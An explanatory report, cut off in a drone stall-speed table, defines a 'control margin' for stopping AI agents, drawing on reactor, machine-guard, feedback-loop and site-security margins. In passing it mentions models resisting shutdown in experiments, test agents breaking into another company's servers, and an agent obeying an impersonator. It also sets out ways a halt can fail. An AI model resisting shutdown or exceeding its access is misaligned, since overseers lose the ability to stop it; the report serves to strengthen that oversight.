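# How to specify a margin of control for halting an AI system

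## What it means to halt an AI system with capacity to spare

A control margin is the spare capacity an operator has to stop an AI system after allowing for the hardest case, in which the system is at its most capable, it has changed in whatever ways it may while running, and part of the stopping equipment is out of action. Engineers build similar reserves into brakes and reactors. No AI standard appears to define a control margin, so the definition below is a working one, and the figures in the examples are invented.

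The need is recent. For years most AI systems produced text or images for a person to look at, and stopping one meant closing a window. Current systems send emails, change records, run code and pay bills. In July 2026 agents under test at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, and the same month a "kill switch" bill reached Congress. On 20 August the United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice on AI agents. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the centre wants organisations to be able to halt autonomous activity at once, if necessary by cutting network access and the link to the model. Such advice establishes that organisations should be able to stop an agent, but not how much stopping ability is enough.

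Suppose a company lets an AI agent handle its suppliers' invoices. The agent reads each invoice, compares it with the order and sends the bank an instruction to pay. An employee sees it paying into an account that doesn't belong to any supplier, and she presses stop. The agent stops within a second, but the instruction it sent a minute earlier is already in the bank's queue, and the bank will carry it out. An opinion article in Gulf News describes a similar case and concludes that the business has to find out whether the payment is pending, completed or still possible to stop. The company's stop button works, but whether the company has enough stopping capacity depends on what it can do about instructions already in the queue.

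### Model, harness, agent, configuration

The model is the trained part of an AI system. It takes in text, images or sound and computes an output. Training produces a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model. Each running instance is a copy. A provider may run thousands of copies at once, and ending one does not affect the others or the file.

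A model does not make payments itself. It produces text specifying a sum and the account it should go to, and conventional software turns that text into a message to the bank. This software, called the harness, connects the model to tools, files and memory and lets it act over many steps. The model and harness together make an agent. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal study of how AI systems can be interrupted, bases much of its argument on this division between model and harness. Because the harness is ordinary software, an operator can stop it with ordinary measures, such as revoking a credential (the password or digital key that opens an account), closing the account or cutting the connection, whatever the model goes on producing.

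Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, is less hopeful. In USA Today he compares the harness to a stage and the model to an actor with understudies, because the harness can call another company's model if the connection to the first one fails. He says a harness is 20 to 30 lines of code that could sit anywhere on the internet, and concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee a stop. That follows for a harness nobody can find. But the invoice agent runs on the company's own server with the company's own bank credentials, so Perez's ordinary measures should be enough to prevent new payments. Much of the disagreement depends on whether the operator knows where the harness is and controls what it can reach.

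The number of agents may also change after launch. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber security agencies of four allied countries, notes that some agentic systems create sub-agents to handle parts of a task and that operators cannot always see these chains of delegation.

The configuration is therefore a better unit for a specification than the model alone. A configuration is a model together with its harness, tools, permissions, computing budget, safeguards and number of copies. An agent that drafts payments for a clerk to release may use the same model as an agent that releases them itself, but the second is a different configuration and is much harder to stop in time.

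### What "halt" can mean

People use the word for at least five different events. The table follows the invoice agent through each.

| What the operator achieves | New payments | The instruction already at the bank | What may continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One process ends | Stop, unless something restarts the program | Goes through | Other copies, scheduled jobs |
| One agent loses its tools | Stop by that route | Goes through, since the credential was valid when the bank accepted it | The agent, which may try another route |
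| Every copy under the operator's control stops | Stop | Goes through | Copies that other parties run |
| Other systems cancel the work they have received | Continue, unless the agent has also stopped | The bank cancels it, if it is still pending | The agent itself |
| Nobody can run the weights any longer | Stop, as far as this model is concerned | Goes through | The harness, with a different model |

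Even the most drastic measure, making the weights unusable, does not affect the payment, which can be stopped only by cancelling it at the bank.

Perez reaches a similar result from the engineering side. He lists six sites where someone can interrupt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the harness, the servers that run the model, the processors, and the power supply. None of them stops everything. If the operator cuts off one tool, the program may retry or find a substitute. If the operator shuts down the harness's server, someone or something can restart the program elsewhere. Cutting the power leaves outside effects untouched and may corrupt the logs. The invoice company uses those logs as its list of payments to cancel, so a harder stop at one site can slow the rest of the halt.

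The phrase "under the operator's control" also limits what a halt must cover. As the Gulf News article points out, a provider's control over its own service does not extend to copies that others run independently. S.B. 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, set the same limit. Its "full shutdown" covered the training run, the model and every derivative that the developer controlled. As Perez observes, that definition does not cover the places where a deployed system acts, so a developer could have complied in full while the bank paid out.

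Withdrawing a service also differs from making its weights unusable. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI developer Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it cut off all of them. It kept the weights, and by 1 July it had restored access worldwide. Making weights unusable would require destroying or locking every stored copy, which no single party can do once a copy has been published or stolen.

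We can cover the payment case by defining a halt as a state in which the system takes no further actions and nothing it started continues on its behalf. For the invoice agent, that means stopping every copy and clearing the bank's queue. If the bank has already paid, there is nothing left to halt, and the company has to recover the money by other means.

### Scope, end state and deadline

A requirement that "the operator can shut the system down" is compatible with almost every row of the table, so a specification has to identify the intended row. Its scope should list the copies and sub-agents it covers and the outside systems whose pending work must also end. For the invoice agent, the scope should include the bank and explicitly exclude copies of the same model at other companies.

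The specification should also describe the state that the halt leaves behind. The European Union's AI Act requires that an overseer can bring a high-risk system to "a halt in a safe state". Perez, who examined forty legal instruments, standards and company policies on AI, finds that neither the Act nor any of the others defines such a state. The omission matters even in a small case. Suppose the halt comes after the bank has accepted an instruction but before the agent has recorded it in the company's ledger. The ledger still shows the invoice as unpaid, so the agent pays it again after a restart. A usable end state for this system would be that no instruction is pending, the ledger agrees with the bank's records, the logs are intact, the old credentials no longer work, and a restart waits for a named person.

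An AI system also has to be halted in time. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control as the point when people can no longer reliably constrain, audit, reverse or halt what the AI is changing within the window needed to prevent serious harm. The researchers applied hazard-analysis methods from established safety engineering to an AI coding agent inside a generic AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. One hazard they identified is a valid kill command that arrives after the agent's harmful output. A slow decision procedure or a warning left in a queue is enough to cause this, even if nothing breaks. The analysis shows how such a delay could arise, but the researchers say they have not confirmed it at any real company.

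The deadline depends on two intervals. Stopping time runs from the first detectable sign of trouble to a confirmed halt. Time to harm runs from the same sign to the harm that the stop is meant to prevent. It is easy to measure the two from different starting points by mistake. According to the Gulf News article, OpenAI's rule for its most severe monitoring alerts is that the activity should pause unless responders establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Those 30 minutes start with the page, which can come after the first sign. If a company borrowed this rule and its bank released payments half an hour after receiving them, the company could follow the rule exactly and still lose the money because the pause came too late.

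### The control margin

Stopping capacity is what the stop routes, and the people who operate them, can achieve within a given time. (A stop route is one means of halting the system, such as revoking credentials or cutting power.) Stopping demand is what it takes to halt a given configuration before it does the harm in question. The margin is the difference:

control margin = stopping capacity − stopping demand,

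with both terms taken in the worst case that the specification admits.

Capacity and demand need a common unit. For the invoice agent, a convenient unit is the payment instruction, which staff can trace and cancel until the bank releases it. Say the company has two clerks whom the bank recognises, and each can cancel 20 instructions in the time available, so capacity is 40. A single copy of the agent never has more than 25 instructions pending, so demand is 25 and the margin is 15.

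Those figures are for an ordinary day. When invoices pile up, the harness can start up to four copies, which raises demand to 100, and one of the clerks may be on holiday, which lowers capacity to 20. If both happen, the margin is −80, even though the stop button works the same as on the ordinary day. If the bank moves the account to instant payments, the time for cancelling shrinks to seconds and capacity falls to roughly zero, although nobody has changed the AI system.

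To estimate capacity, a specification writer needs a list of stop routes, measured times for each (including the time people take to decide), and an account of which routes could fail together. If the clerks and the engineers all log in through one system, a single outage stops both groups from acting. To estimate demand, the writer needs to know the most capable configuration, meaning the one the system could reach that is hardest to stop in time. Finding it takes elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability in a test. Demand also has to include an allowance for modifications, which are changes made after the last test that can affect what the system does or how anyone can stop it. The writer then compares the resulting margin with the required margin, the smallest with which the system may run. Some cases will always lie outside the specification, such as a simultaneous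 collapse of the company's network and the bank's, and the writer should record these exclusions because the margin doesn't cover them.

Two existing works contain parts of this idea, though neither includes the subtraction itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats practical intervention capacity as a property of the whole arrangement around a system. This capacity depends on whether people can observe the activity and identify its source, whether those responsible have effective authority, and whether they can interrupt the relevant parts while essential functions continue. The analysis also considers how much important functions depend on the system and what independent fallback exists. At the invoice company, for example, if nobody remembers how to pay suppliers by hand, every hour of a halt is expensive and staff will hesitate to call one. Carlucci and colleagues use the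 phrase "reduced control margin" in passing to describe how safeguards drift as exceptions to permissions accumulate and reviewers' workloads grow.

### Willingness and authority

Vincent Conitzer's *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) draws on an established distinction between motivational control, which works on what a system is inclined to do, and capability control, which limits what it can do. Control margin is a matter of capability control. Some models have interfered with their own shutdown in experiments, so a specification that counted the agent's cooperation as stopping capacity would rely on something that could be missing in the very case it was written for. Even full cooperation has limits, since the invoice agent may obey at once without affecting the bank's queue.

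An AI system can also be too ready to obey. Perez describes a documented case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's.

Legal authority is separate from both. In the invoice company, the engineer on night duty can kill the process but has no authority to instruct the bank, while the finance director can instruct the bank but may not know which payments to name. Perez offers some evidence that authority and capacity are separate more generally. He had two language models from different laboratories independently code some 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. Nobody stopped the system in roughly 80 percent of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis. Where a stop was possible but did not happen, the gap was mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic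 and societal harms, and mostly technical for physical harms and for agents. The 80 percent is a weak guide to how often stops succeed, because incidents that someone halted early probably go unreported. The split between legal and technical gaps is more useful, because it suggests that people given the right to stop an agent will often still lack the means.

Formal authority to halt a system may also belong to no one in particular, or to someone with little reason to use it. Carlucci and colleagues found that the public record on leading AI developers describes a power to pause or restrict a system without naming who holds it, though the companies may well have assigned it internally. Michael Vermeer of RAND, a research organisation, told USA Today that shutting off a data centre stops everything in it and exposes the company to liability and angry customers. He argues that the people who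 can shut it off are unlikely ever to do so if they are not liable for failing to act.

These difficulties grow with the number of parties. Within one building or data centre, Vermeer says, a halt could be "trivially easy" because someone can pull a plug or block the internet connection. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) makes the same point about data centres, but describes it as unclear whether anyone could shut down a system that had spread widely across personal computers. Most commercial agents fall in between. One firm runs the model and another runs the harness, often across several data centres, so each firm can stop only its own part. Those data centres also have backup systems that preserve workloads through an outage, as The Indian Express (2026) notes, which works against a halt.

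Voluntary cooperation can provide some of the capacity needed to halt a system. When the Conficker computer worm spread from 2008, antivirus companies, domain registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but a participant whom Perez quotes recalled that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". The invoice company therefore needs to know whether its contract obliges the bank to cancel a pending payment on request, how quickly, and at what hours. Without such a term, the company cannot include cancellation in its worst-case capacity.

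## How reactors, machines, feedback systems and guarded sites are given a margin

People in several older fields already calculate margins of roughly this kind: reactor operators for control rods, machine builders for light curtains, control engineers for feedback loops and security planners for guards. The figures in the worked examples are again invented.

### Reactors: the most effective rod stays out

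A nuclear reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which splitting nuclei release neutrons that split further nuclei. The multiplication factor, k, is the number of fissions in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. At k = 1 the reactor is critical, which means that its power holds steady. Below 1 the reaction dies away and above 1 it grows. Engineers express the distance from the steady state as reactivity:

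ρ = (k − 1) / k.

Engineers often count reactivity in hundred-thousandths, or pcm, because useful values are small. A reactor with k = 0.98 has a reactivity of about −2,040 pcm, so an engineer would call it subcritical by 2,040 pcm.

A small increase in k can have a large effect. At Chicago Pile-1, the first reactor, Enrico Fermi's team raised k to 1.0006 in December 1942, or 60 pcm above critical. According to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, the radioactivity then doubled every two minutes and had grown about 16,000-fold when Fermi shut the pile down 28 minutes later. The essay puts prompt criticality, where the reaction grows too fast for anyone to intervene, at about 650 pcm above critical.

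Operators stop a reactor by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons. The reactivity that a rod removes is called its worth. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Shutdown margin* defines the margin as the amount of reactivity by which a reactor is subcritical, or would immediately become subcritical, with every rod fully inserted except the one of highest worth, which is assumed to be fully withdrawn. This assumption is called the stuck-rod criterion. *Reactor Operation* (1993), a US Department of Energy training handbook, adds that the margin must exist throughout the life of the core, including while the reactor is running. It gives a typical requirement of one to five percent reactivity (1,000 to 5,000 pcm).

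A calculation for a reactor running at full power might go like this:

| Step | Change (pcm) | Remaining (pcm) |
|---|---|---|
| Worth of all rods | | 8,000 |
| Most effective rod stuck out | −1,500 | 6,500 |
| Uncertainty of 10% in the remaining worth | −650 | 5,850 |
| Reactivity added as the reactor cools | −3,500 | 2,350 |
| Required margin | | 1,300 |

The reactor passes with 1,050 pcm to spare. A specification has to state the order of the steps because it affects the result. An engineer who took the 10 percent off all 8,000 pcm before subtracting the stuck rod's worth would get 2,200 pcm instead of 2,350.

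The stuck-rod criterion subtracts the most valuable rod, regardless of how likely a rod is to jam. If operators know that another rod is jammed, they must subtract that one too. If the jammed rod is worth 1,200 pcm, the remaining rods are worth 5,300. The uncertainty allowance reduces this to 4,770, and cooling reduces it to 1,270, which is 30 short of the requirement. The NRC therefore calls for an evaluation whenever a rod fails to drop during an emergency shutdown, to check whether the rods still have enough worth.

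The calculation includes a cooling step because the rods drop into a hot reactor, and most power reactors become more reactive as they cool. Denser water slows neutrons more effectively, and cooler uranium captures fewer of them without splitting. Xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, also decays in the days after a shutdown. A reactor that is safely subcritical an hour after the rods drop may therefore be closer to critical two days later. The margin should be calculated for a cold core with no xenon left, and a full calculation would include a separate line for xenon.

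Reactivity also changes over the months between refuellings. Manufacturers mix absorbing materials into fresh fuel to reduce its initial reactivity. If the absorber burns away faster than the fuel, the core is at its most reactive some months into the cycle, and a test on the first day overstates the margin. Engineers correct for this by subtracting the expected rise in reactivity from the measured margin. With a rise of 400 pcm, the reactor in the example would have a margin of 1,950 pcm left, which is still enough.

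The allowance for uncertainty depends on the quality of the evidence. In explanatory notes to one set of operating limits, the NRC observes that a shutdown test is less uncertain when operators have measured which rod is most effective. When they rely on calculation alone, for instance while loading fuel, they add margin. If measurement justified an allowance of 5 percent in the example instead of 10, the reactor's calculated margin would increase by 325 pcm with no change to the hardware.

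Control rods that are already partly inserted can contribute less to a shutdown, so the capacity already in use doesn't count as reserve. During operation, operators keep one group of rods, the shutdown banks, fully out of the core and use another group for fine adjustment. If the measured worth of all the rods, less the worst stuck rod, falls below what a shutdown requires, a plant specification filed with the NRC tightens the limits on how far the adjusting rods may be inserted.

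The required 1,300 pcm comes from accident analysis. In its notes for the U.S. EPR, a reactor design, the NRC describes the minimum margin as an initial condition of the safety analyses. The analysts assume that the reactor has this margin and that the most effective control rod is stuck, then check that the fuel stays within its limits in each accident. For a cold, shut-down reactor, the main analysis that relies on the margin covers the dilution of boron, an absorber dissolved in the cooling water. If unborated water gets in, reactivity rises. A margin of zero would satisfy the definition of "not critical" but leave no room for that rise.

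Operators can also demonstrate a shutdown margin physically. An older plant specification on file with the NRC requires k to stay below 0.997 with the control blade that has the largest effect on k fully withdrawn. To verify this, the operators withdraw that blade and then pull a neighbouring blade to a position known to add at least 0.003 to k. If the reactor is still subcritical, it had the required reserve. That reserve is about 300 pcm, well below the Department of Energy's typical range, so one plant's required figure doesn't indicate what another plant needs.

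### Machines: distance as a measure of time

A light curtain is a row of beams in front of a dangerous machine such as a press. When a hand breaks a beam, the controls stop the press. The hand keeps moving while the press comes to a stop, so the installer has to place the curtain far enough away that the press stops before the hand reaches it.

The international rule for that distance is ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), better known as ISO 13855, whose third edition replaced that of 2010. It defines the separation distance, S, as the minimum distance between the point where the protective device triggers and the hazard zone, such that no part of the body arrives before the hazardous machine function ends. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide by a maker of safety equipment, gives the current formula:

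S = (K × T) + D<sub>DS</sub> + Z.

K is the speed of approach, which Pilz gives as 2,000 millimetres per second for arms and hands and 1,600 for walking. T is the overall response time, from when the sensor triggers until the machine reaches the intended level of risk. D<sub>DS</sub> is the reaching distance, or how far a part of the body can get past the device before triggering it, as when fingertips slip between two beams. Z covers supplementary distances. S must be at least 100 millimetres.

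Suppose a press has a response time of 0.25 seconds, a reaching distance of 130 millimetres and a supplement of 20 millimetres. At hand speed, S = 2,000 × 0.25 + 130 + 20 = 650 millimetres. Because this exceeds 500 millimetres, the installer may recalculate at walking speed, provided the new S is at least 500 millimetres. The result is 1,600 × 0.25 + 130 + 20 = 550 millimetres. If the curtain is 600 millimetres from the press, the margin is 50 millimetres.

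If the brake wears until the press takes 0.30 seconds to stop, the required distance rises to 630 millimetres and the same curtain is 30 millimetres too close. Each extra hundredth of a second of stopping time adds 16 millimetres to the required distance.

Because T matters so much, installers use a pessimistic value for it. *Safety standard EN ISO 13855*, in the trade magazine Drives and Controls, reports that an installer who measures T takes the highest of ten readings, so the slowest stop determines the distance. According to ISO, T also typically includes tolerances for measurement error and for conditions such as friction.

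When a machine has several hazard zones, the installer calculates the distance needed between the detection zone and each hazard, considers whether someone could reach over, under, around or through the safeguard, and uses the largest result. The distance is measured along the shortest line from the detection zone to the hazard, wherever the person enters.

The ISO standard bases its approach speeds on practical experience of people walking and reaching, and does not consider running, jumping or falling. Someone running at four metres per second would cover a metre in the quarter of a second that the press needs to stop, so they would reach it while it was still moving, even if the curtain complied in full. The standard applies only to people aged 14 and over, so a compliant curtain may also fail to protect a visiting child. It does not cover material that a machine throws out.

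The response time ends when the machine reaches the intended level of risk, which may not be when it stops moving. ISO notes that a machine can become safe enough while its parts are still moving, and that a hazard such as a rotating laser beam can move while the machine stands still. For mobile machines, the new edition adds a calculation for cases where the direction of a person's approach is unknown. In these cases the hazard may move towards the person during the stop, changing the safe distance as it moves.

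### Feedback loops: how much stronger the reaction may get

An autopilot measures an aircraft's heading, compares it with the intended one and moves the rudder to reduce the difference. This is a feedback loop, and its gain is the strength of the correction for a given error. Each correction acts after a delay. If the gain is too high, the aircraft has already swung back by the time the correction takes effect, and the rudder pushes it past the intended heading. Each swing is then larger than the one before, and the loop is unstable.

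The gain margin is the factor by which the gain can increase before this happens. A standard textbook loop shows how to find it:

L(s) = K / (s(s + 1)(s + 2)).

Here K is the gain and s is the variable that engineers use to describe how a signal changes over time. The factor 1/s accumulates its input, as a motor accumulates speed into position, and the other two factors are delays of about one second and half a second. With the loop closed, its behaviour depends on the solutions of

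s³ + 3s² + 2s + K = 0.

Disturbances fade if every solution has a negative real part. On the boundary between fading and growing, the loop oscillates steadily at some frequency ω, so s = iω. Substituting this gives K = 3ω² from the real part and ω³ = 2ω from the imaginary part, so ω² = 2 and K = 6. The loop is stable for any gain between 0 and 6. At K = 2, the gain margin is 6/2 = 3.

At the critical frequency, a correction arrives exactly half a cycle late and reinforces the error it was meant to remove. With K = 2, it comes back at a third of its original size, then a ninth, and so on until it fades. With K = 6, it comes back at full size every time. The margin is the ratio of these two gains, but engineers often measure gain in decibels, a logarithmic scale, so that they can subtract instead of divide. The limit of 6 is 15.6 decibels and the working gain of 2 is 6.0, which leaves a margin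 of about 9.5 decibels.

A gain margin protects against a change in gain, such as a motor that pushes harder than expected from its data sheet, but not against extra delay. At K = 2, the same loop becomes unstable if something such as a slow network between the sensor and the controller adds about 0.76 seconds of delay, even though the gain has not changed. Engineers therefore also calculate a phase margin, which measures tolerance of delay. In this loop it is about 33 degrees.

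In the 1960s and 1970s, control theorists developed ways to compute the best controller instead of tuning one by hand. The linear-quadratic regulator, or LQR, minimises a weighted sum of squared errors and squared control effort. It assumes that the controller has access to the complete state of the system, including quantities that real sensors might miss. Under that assumption, LQR has proven stability margins. The loop stays stable if the gain falls by half or rises without limit, and its phase margin is at least 60 degrees. The guarantee also depends on some technical assumptions (Tu, 2017).

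Real sensors are noisy and incomplete, so the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) regulator combines a regulator with a filter that estimates the state from noisy measurements. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that this combination has no guaranteed margins, even though the filter and the regulator are each optimal for their own task.

His proof is a counterexample with two state variables, one control input and one noisy measurement. Suppose the actuator's real strength is m times what the filter assumes, so that m = 1 means the model is exactly right. Doyle showed that a necessary condition for stability is

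1 + (1 − m)df > 0,

where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). The designer chooses q, which sets how heavily errors count against control effort, and σ is the strength of the random disturbance in the model. The condition fails once m exceeds 1 + 1/(df). With q and σ both equal to 1, an actuator about 5.6 percent stronger than expected is enough to reach that limit. With both at 100 the figure is 0.7 percent, and with both at 10,000 it is about 0.01 percent. By choosing q and σ, one can make the margin as small as one likes, and every one of these controllers is optimal by its own criterion.

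An LQG controller can still have a generous margin, and Doyle suggested that designers might improve a poor one by adding fictitious noise to the filter's model. But designers cannot infer the margin from the method, so Doyle concluded that they have to test the margins of each specific design, as their predecessors did. He also pointed out that the margins shrink as designers put less weight on control effort or assume more disturbance, two adjustments that engineers had often considered ways to make a design more robust.

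### Guarded sites: a race between intruder and guards

People who protect nuclear material against theft and sabotage have to allow for an opponent who looks for the weakest point. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sets out the method in its *Handbook on the Design of Physical Protection Systems* (2021). A protection system has to detect an intruder, delay them and bring a response that interrupts them before the theft or sabotage is complete.

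Suppose a fence sensor detects an intruder who still needs 240 seconds to reach the material and remove it. The guards need 180 seconds from that signal to get into position, which leaves a margin of 60 seconds. If they needed 250 seconds, they would be ten seconds late even if the alarm worked perfectly.

By the IAEA's definition, a chance to detect an intruder is timely if the response time is shorter than the intruder's remaining task time, with both measured from the first sensing. A training text from Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL) in the United States uses the same comparison but measures both times from the alarm. Either starting point works if the planner uses it for both intervals. The 180 seconds must therefore include the time an operator spends checking a camera image to decide whether the alarm is real.

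Delay helps the guards only after an intruder has been detected. A steel gate that takes five minutes to cut through adds five minutes to the margin if the first sensor is in front of it, but nothing if the first sensor is behind it, because the guards don't know anyone is there until the intruder is through the gate.

Most sites have several sensors, and each may miss an intruder. Consider one route into a site where the guards need 180 seconds:

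| Sensor | Chance of detection | Intruder's remaining time | Timely? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.50 | 240 s | Yes, by 60 s |
| Building door | 0.80 | 200 s | Yes, by 20 s |
| Vault | 0.95 | 60 s | No |

The probability of interruption, P<sub>I</sub>, is the chance that at least one timely sensor detects the intruder:

P<sub>I</sub> = 1 − (1 − P<sub>1</sub>)(1 − P<sub>2</sub>) ··· (1 − P<sub>n</sub>).

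The formula includes only timely sensors, so here P<sub>I</sub> = 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.90. The vault sensor contributes nothing, although it is the most reliable of the three. The building door is the critical detection point, the last place where detection still leaves the guards enough time. If a locked gate adds 30 seconds to the guards' response time, bringing it to 210 seconds, the door is no longer timely and P<sub>I</sub> falls from 0.90 to 0.50.

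Guards who arrive in time must still defeat the intruder, so the IAEA multiplies P<sub>I</sub> by the probability that they do so once they have interrupted the attempt. If that probability is 0.80, the system as a whole has a 0.72 probability of working on this route.

The calculation has to cover every credible route. In the handbook's illustration, an intruder can cross the perimeter at a gate or a fence, then enter through one of two doors or two walls, which makes eight routes to the target. The planner calculates P<sub>I</sub> for each route and judges the whole design by the lowest. Suppose an intruder at the example site could climb the fence and break through a wall that has no sensor. The fence would then offer the only chance of timely detection, and the route's P<sub>I</sub> of 0.50 would be the figure for the whole site, however good the door sensor is.

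No site can withstand every conceivable attack, so the state limits the abilities that an attacker is assumed to have. It sets these limits in a design basis threat, which describes the adversaries a site must be able to resist. Within those limits, the IAEA's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025) recommends attack scenarios that present the greatest practicable challenge. These may include diversions, the loss of part of the response force, or help from an employee. Employees are especially hard to defend against because they have access, authority and knowledge that outsiders lack, and they may begin an attack from well inside the fence. The guidance also recommends a review after any change to equipment or procedures, to confirm that the new arrangement works as designed and that staff know how to operate it.

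The times in these calculations are also uncertain. In *Development of a Statistically Based Access Delay Timeline Methodology* (2013), Rivera, Robinson and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories worked on a statistical treatment of the delay that barriers cause. A simple version shows why this is useful. If the 240 and 180 seconds are averages of independent, normally distributed times with standard deviations of 30 and 20 seconds, the margin still averages 60 seconds, but its standard deviation is √(30² + 20²), or about 36. The guards would then arrive too late in roughly 5 percent of cases, a risk that a planner would omit by reporting only the 60-second average.

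### The common recipe

The four methods can be reduced to five steps. These steps are this report's synthesis, not a published procedure, and whether they suit AI is a separate question.

| Step | Reactor | Machine guard | Feedback loop | Guarded site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a common unit | Reactivity | Distance | Gain | Time |
| Assume the worst condition | Cold core at its most reactive | Slowest measured stop, most demanding route | Frequency at which corrections reinforce errors | Most vulnerable route within the design basis threat |
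| Remove a component | Most effective rod | Not part of the distance formula | Not part of the gain margin | Part of the response force, in some scenarios |
| Allow for uncertainty | Deduction from rod worth | Tolerances in the response time | The margin itself | Detection probabilities, spread in times |
| Compare with a required minimum | Figure from accident analysis | The separation distance | Often a factor of two, by convention | Level of performance set by the authorities |

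The unit is chosen first because capacity and demand are usually measured in different units. For example, a press's stopping time can be compared with a hand's approach only after the time is multiplied by the hand's speed to give a distance. This conversion can be wrong if the person moves faster than the assumed speed, such as by running.

The worst case that a margin must cover always has limits. Reactor engineers consider a cold core, ISO's committee considered people walking and reaching toward a machine, and a state decides which attackers a site must resist.

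The fields differ most in whether they calculate the margin with a component removed. The reactor rule leaves out the most effective control rod, even when every rod has passed its tests. The separation distance for machines assumes that the light curtain and the brake both work, and other standards cover faults in the control circuits. The gain margin has no equivalent step, so a loop with a margin of 3 can still fail at once if its only sensor breaks. Anyone who uses the gain margin as a model has to add the step of removing a component.

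The uncertainty allowance covers errors in the estimates and is separate from the allowance for the lost component. The reactor example subtracts 1,500 pcm for the stuck rod and another 650 pcm for uncertainty about the other rods. Treating the stuck-rod allowance as covering both would have given a result of 3,000 pcm instead of 2,350 pcm.

The required minimum also means different things in different fields. For the press, the formula gives the minimum itself, so a curtain at exactly 550 millimetres complies with no extra distance. For the reactor, the calculation gives the margin left after a shutdown, which must be at least 1,300 pcm because the accident analysis starts from that figure. If a specification required only "a positive margin", the reactor would comply with 1 pcm left.

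## Where the comparison with physical systems fails

The recipe relies on conditions that reactor and machine engineers can usually take for granted. Demand and capacity are measured in the same unit, and demand has a known upper limit. Components don't fail on purpose, the hazard stays in one place, and engineers can test the worst case or something close to it. An AI system can break any of these conditions, but each problem has at least a partial remedy.

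### A common unit

The worth of a control rod and the effect of cooling are both changes in reactivity, so an engineer can subtract one from the other. An AI system's abilities and its operator's powers have no common unit. A model's score on a programming test, for example, can't be converted into a number of credentials to revoke. Counting payment instructions worked for the invoice agent because that agent could do only one kind of harm. If it were also allowed to email suppliers, it could do a second kind of harm that can't be measured in payments. Staff could cancel every pending payment and still be unable to recall an email that disclosed another supplier's bank details.

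Time is the best substitute, as it is for guarded sites. For each kind of harm, the specification writer subtracts the stopping time from the time to harm, then reports the smallest result. If a halt takes 10 minutes, a payment that the bank releases after 30 minutes has a margin of 20 minutes, while an email that leaves at once has a margin of −10. Averaging the two would give +5 and hide the email problem. The company would have to hold outgoing messages for at least 10 minutes or withdraw the system's permission to send them. Time works less well for harm with no clear beginning, such as small errors that build up in a ledger over months. The number of entries that staff can check and reverse might be a better measure there.

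### An upper limit on demand

A reactor's designers know what fuel is in the core and can calculate its most reactive state. AI developers cannot calculate a model's abilities from its weights. They have to test for them, and a better harness may later bring out abilities that the tests missed.

In an essay on the If Anyone Builds It website, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would kill everyone, use Chicago Pile-1 to illustrate this difference. They note that the pile had few of the precautions people now expect. It stood under the stands of a university sports ground in a major city, with no containment building. In their account, Fermi protected Chicago by working out the rules in advance. Before the final withdrawal of the control rod, he announced that the radioactivity would climb without levelling off. He also knew that the reaction would run away about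 0.65 percent above the critical point, and he stopped less than a tenth of the way there. Someone who had only watched smaller piles warm up and settle would have had no reason to expect either threshold. Yudkowsky and Soares think that people understand AI far less well than Fermi understood chain reactions, and could cross a comparable threshold without knowing it was there.

The 0.65 percent figure lies above the critical point, so it is not a shutdown margin, which is measured below that point. The comparison is about knowing where a limit lies, and even physicists have been wrong about that. The essay cites Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test that had three times the expected yield because its designers had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert.

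Critics of the wider argument doubt that intelligence brings as much power as Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of their book, argues that organisms, battles and elections are too complex for anyone to predict, so even a superhuman system would need slow experiments in the real world. The review adds that such a system would start with far fewer resources than governments have. If the review is right, people would have longer to respond to the gravest dangers. But that doesn't limit how fast a particular agent can act, and the invoice agent needs no superhuman ability to send payments faster than two clerks can cancel them.

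Other critics object to nuclear comparisons in general. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, mostly from weapons, treaties and institutions. She records objections that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of technology while AI has uses throughout the economy, that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that its development is fast and uncertain. She argues that a comparison can be useful even where it fails, because the reason a nuclear policy would not work for AI is itself a lesson. For shutdown margins, this reasoning suggests looking for a limit on demand outside the model.

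Such a limit exists when the harm depends on a physical or financial quantity that someone can cap. Consider a fixed-wing drone that takes its commands from a language model. *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness* (2026) describes connecting language models to drones as a safety and security problem, because the model can hallucinate (produce false or baseless output) and the deployment gives attackers a way in. Nobody can list every command the model might issue. But a wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, below a speed that engineers can calculate. In a level turn, this speed rises with the bank angle φ:

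V<sub>stall</sub>(φ) = V<sub>stall</sub>(0) / √(cos φ).

Suppose the drone stalls at 12 metres per second in straight flight, and conventional onboard software rejects any command to fly slower than 16.

| Bank angle | Stall speed (m/s) | Margin at 16 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 12.0 | 4.0 |
| 45° | 14.3 | 1.7 |
| 60° | 17.0 | −1.0 |

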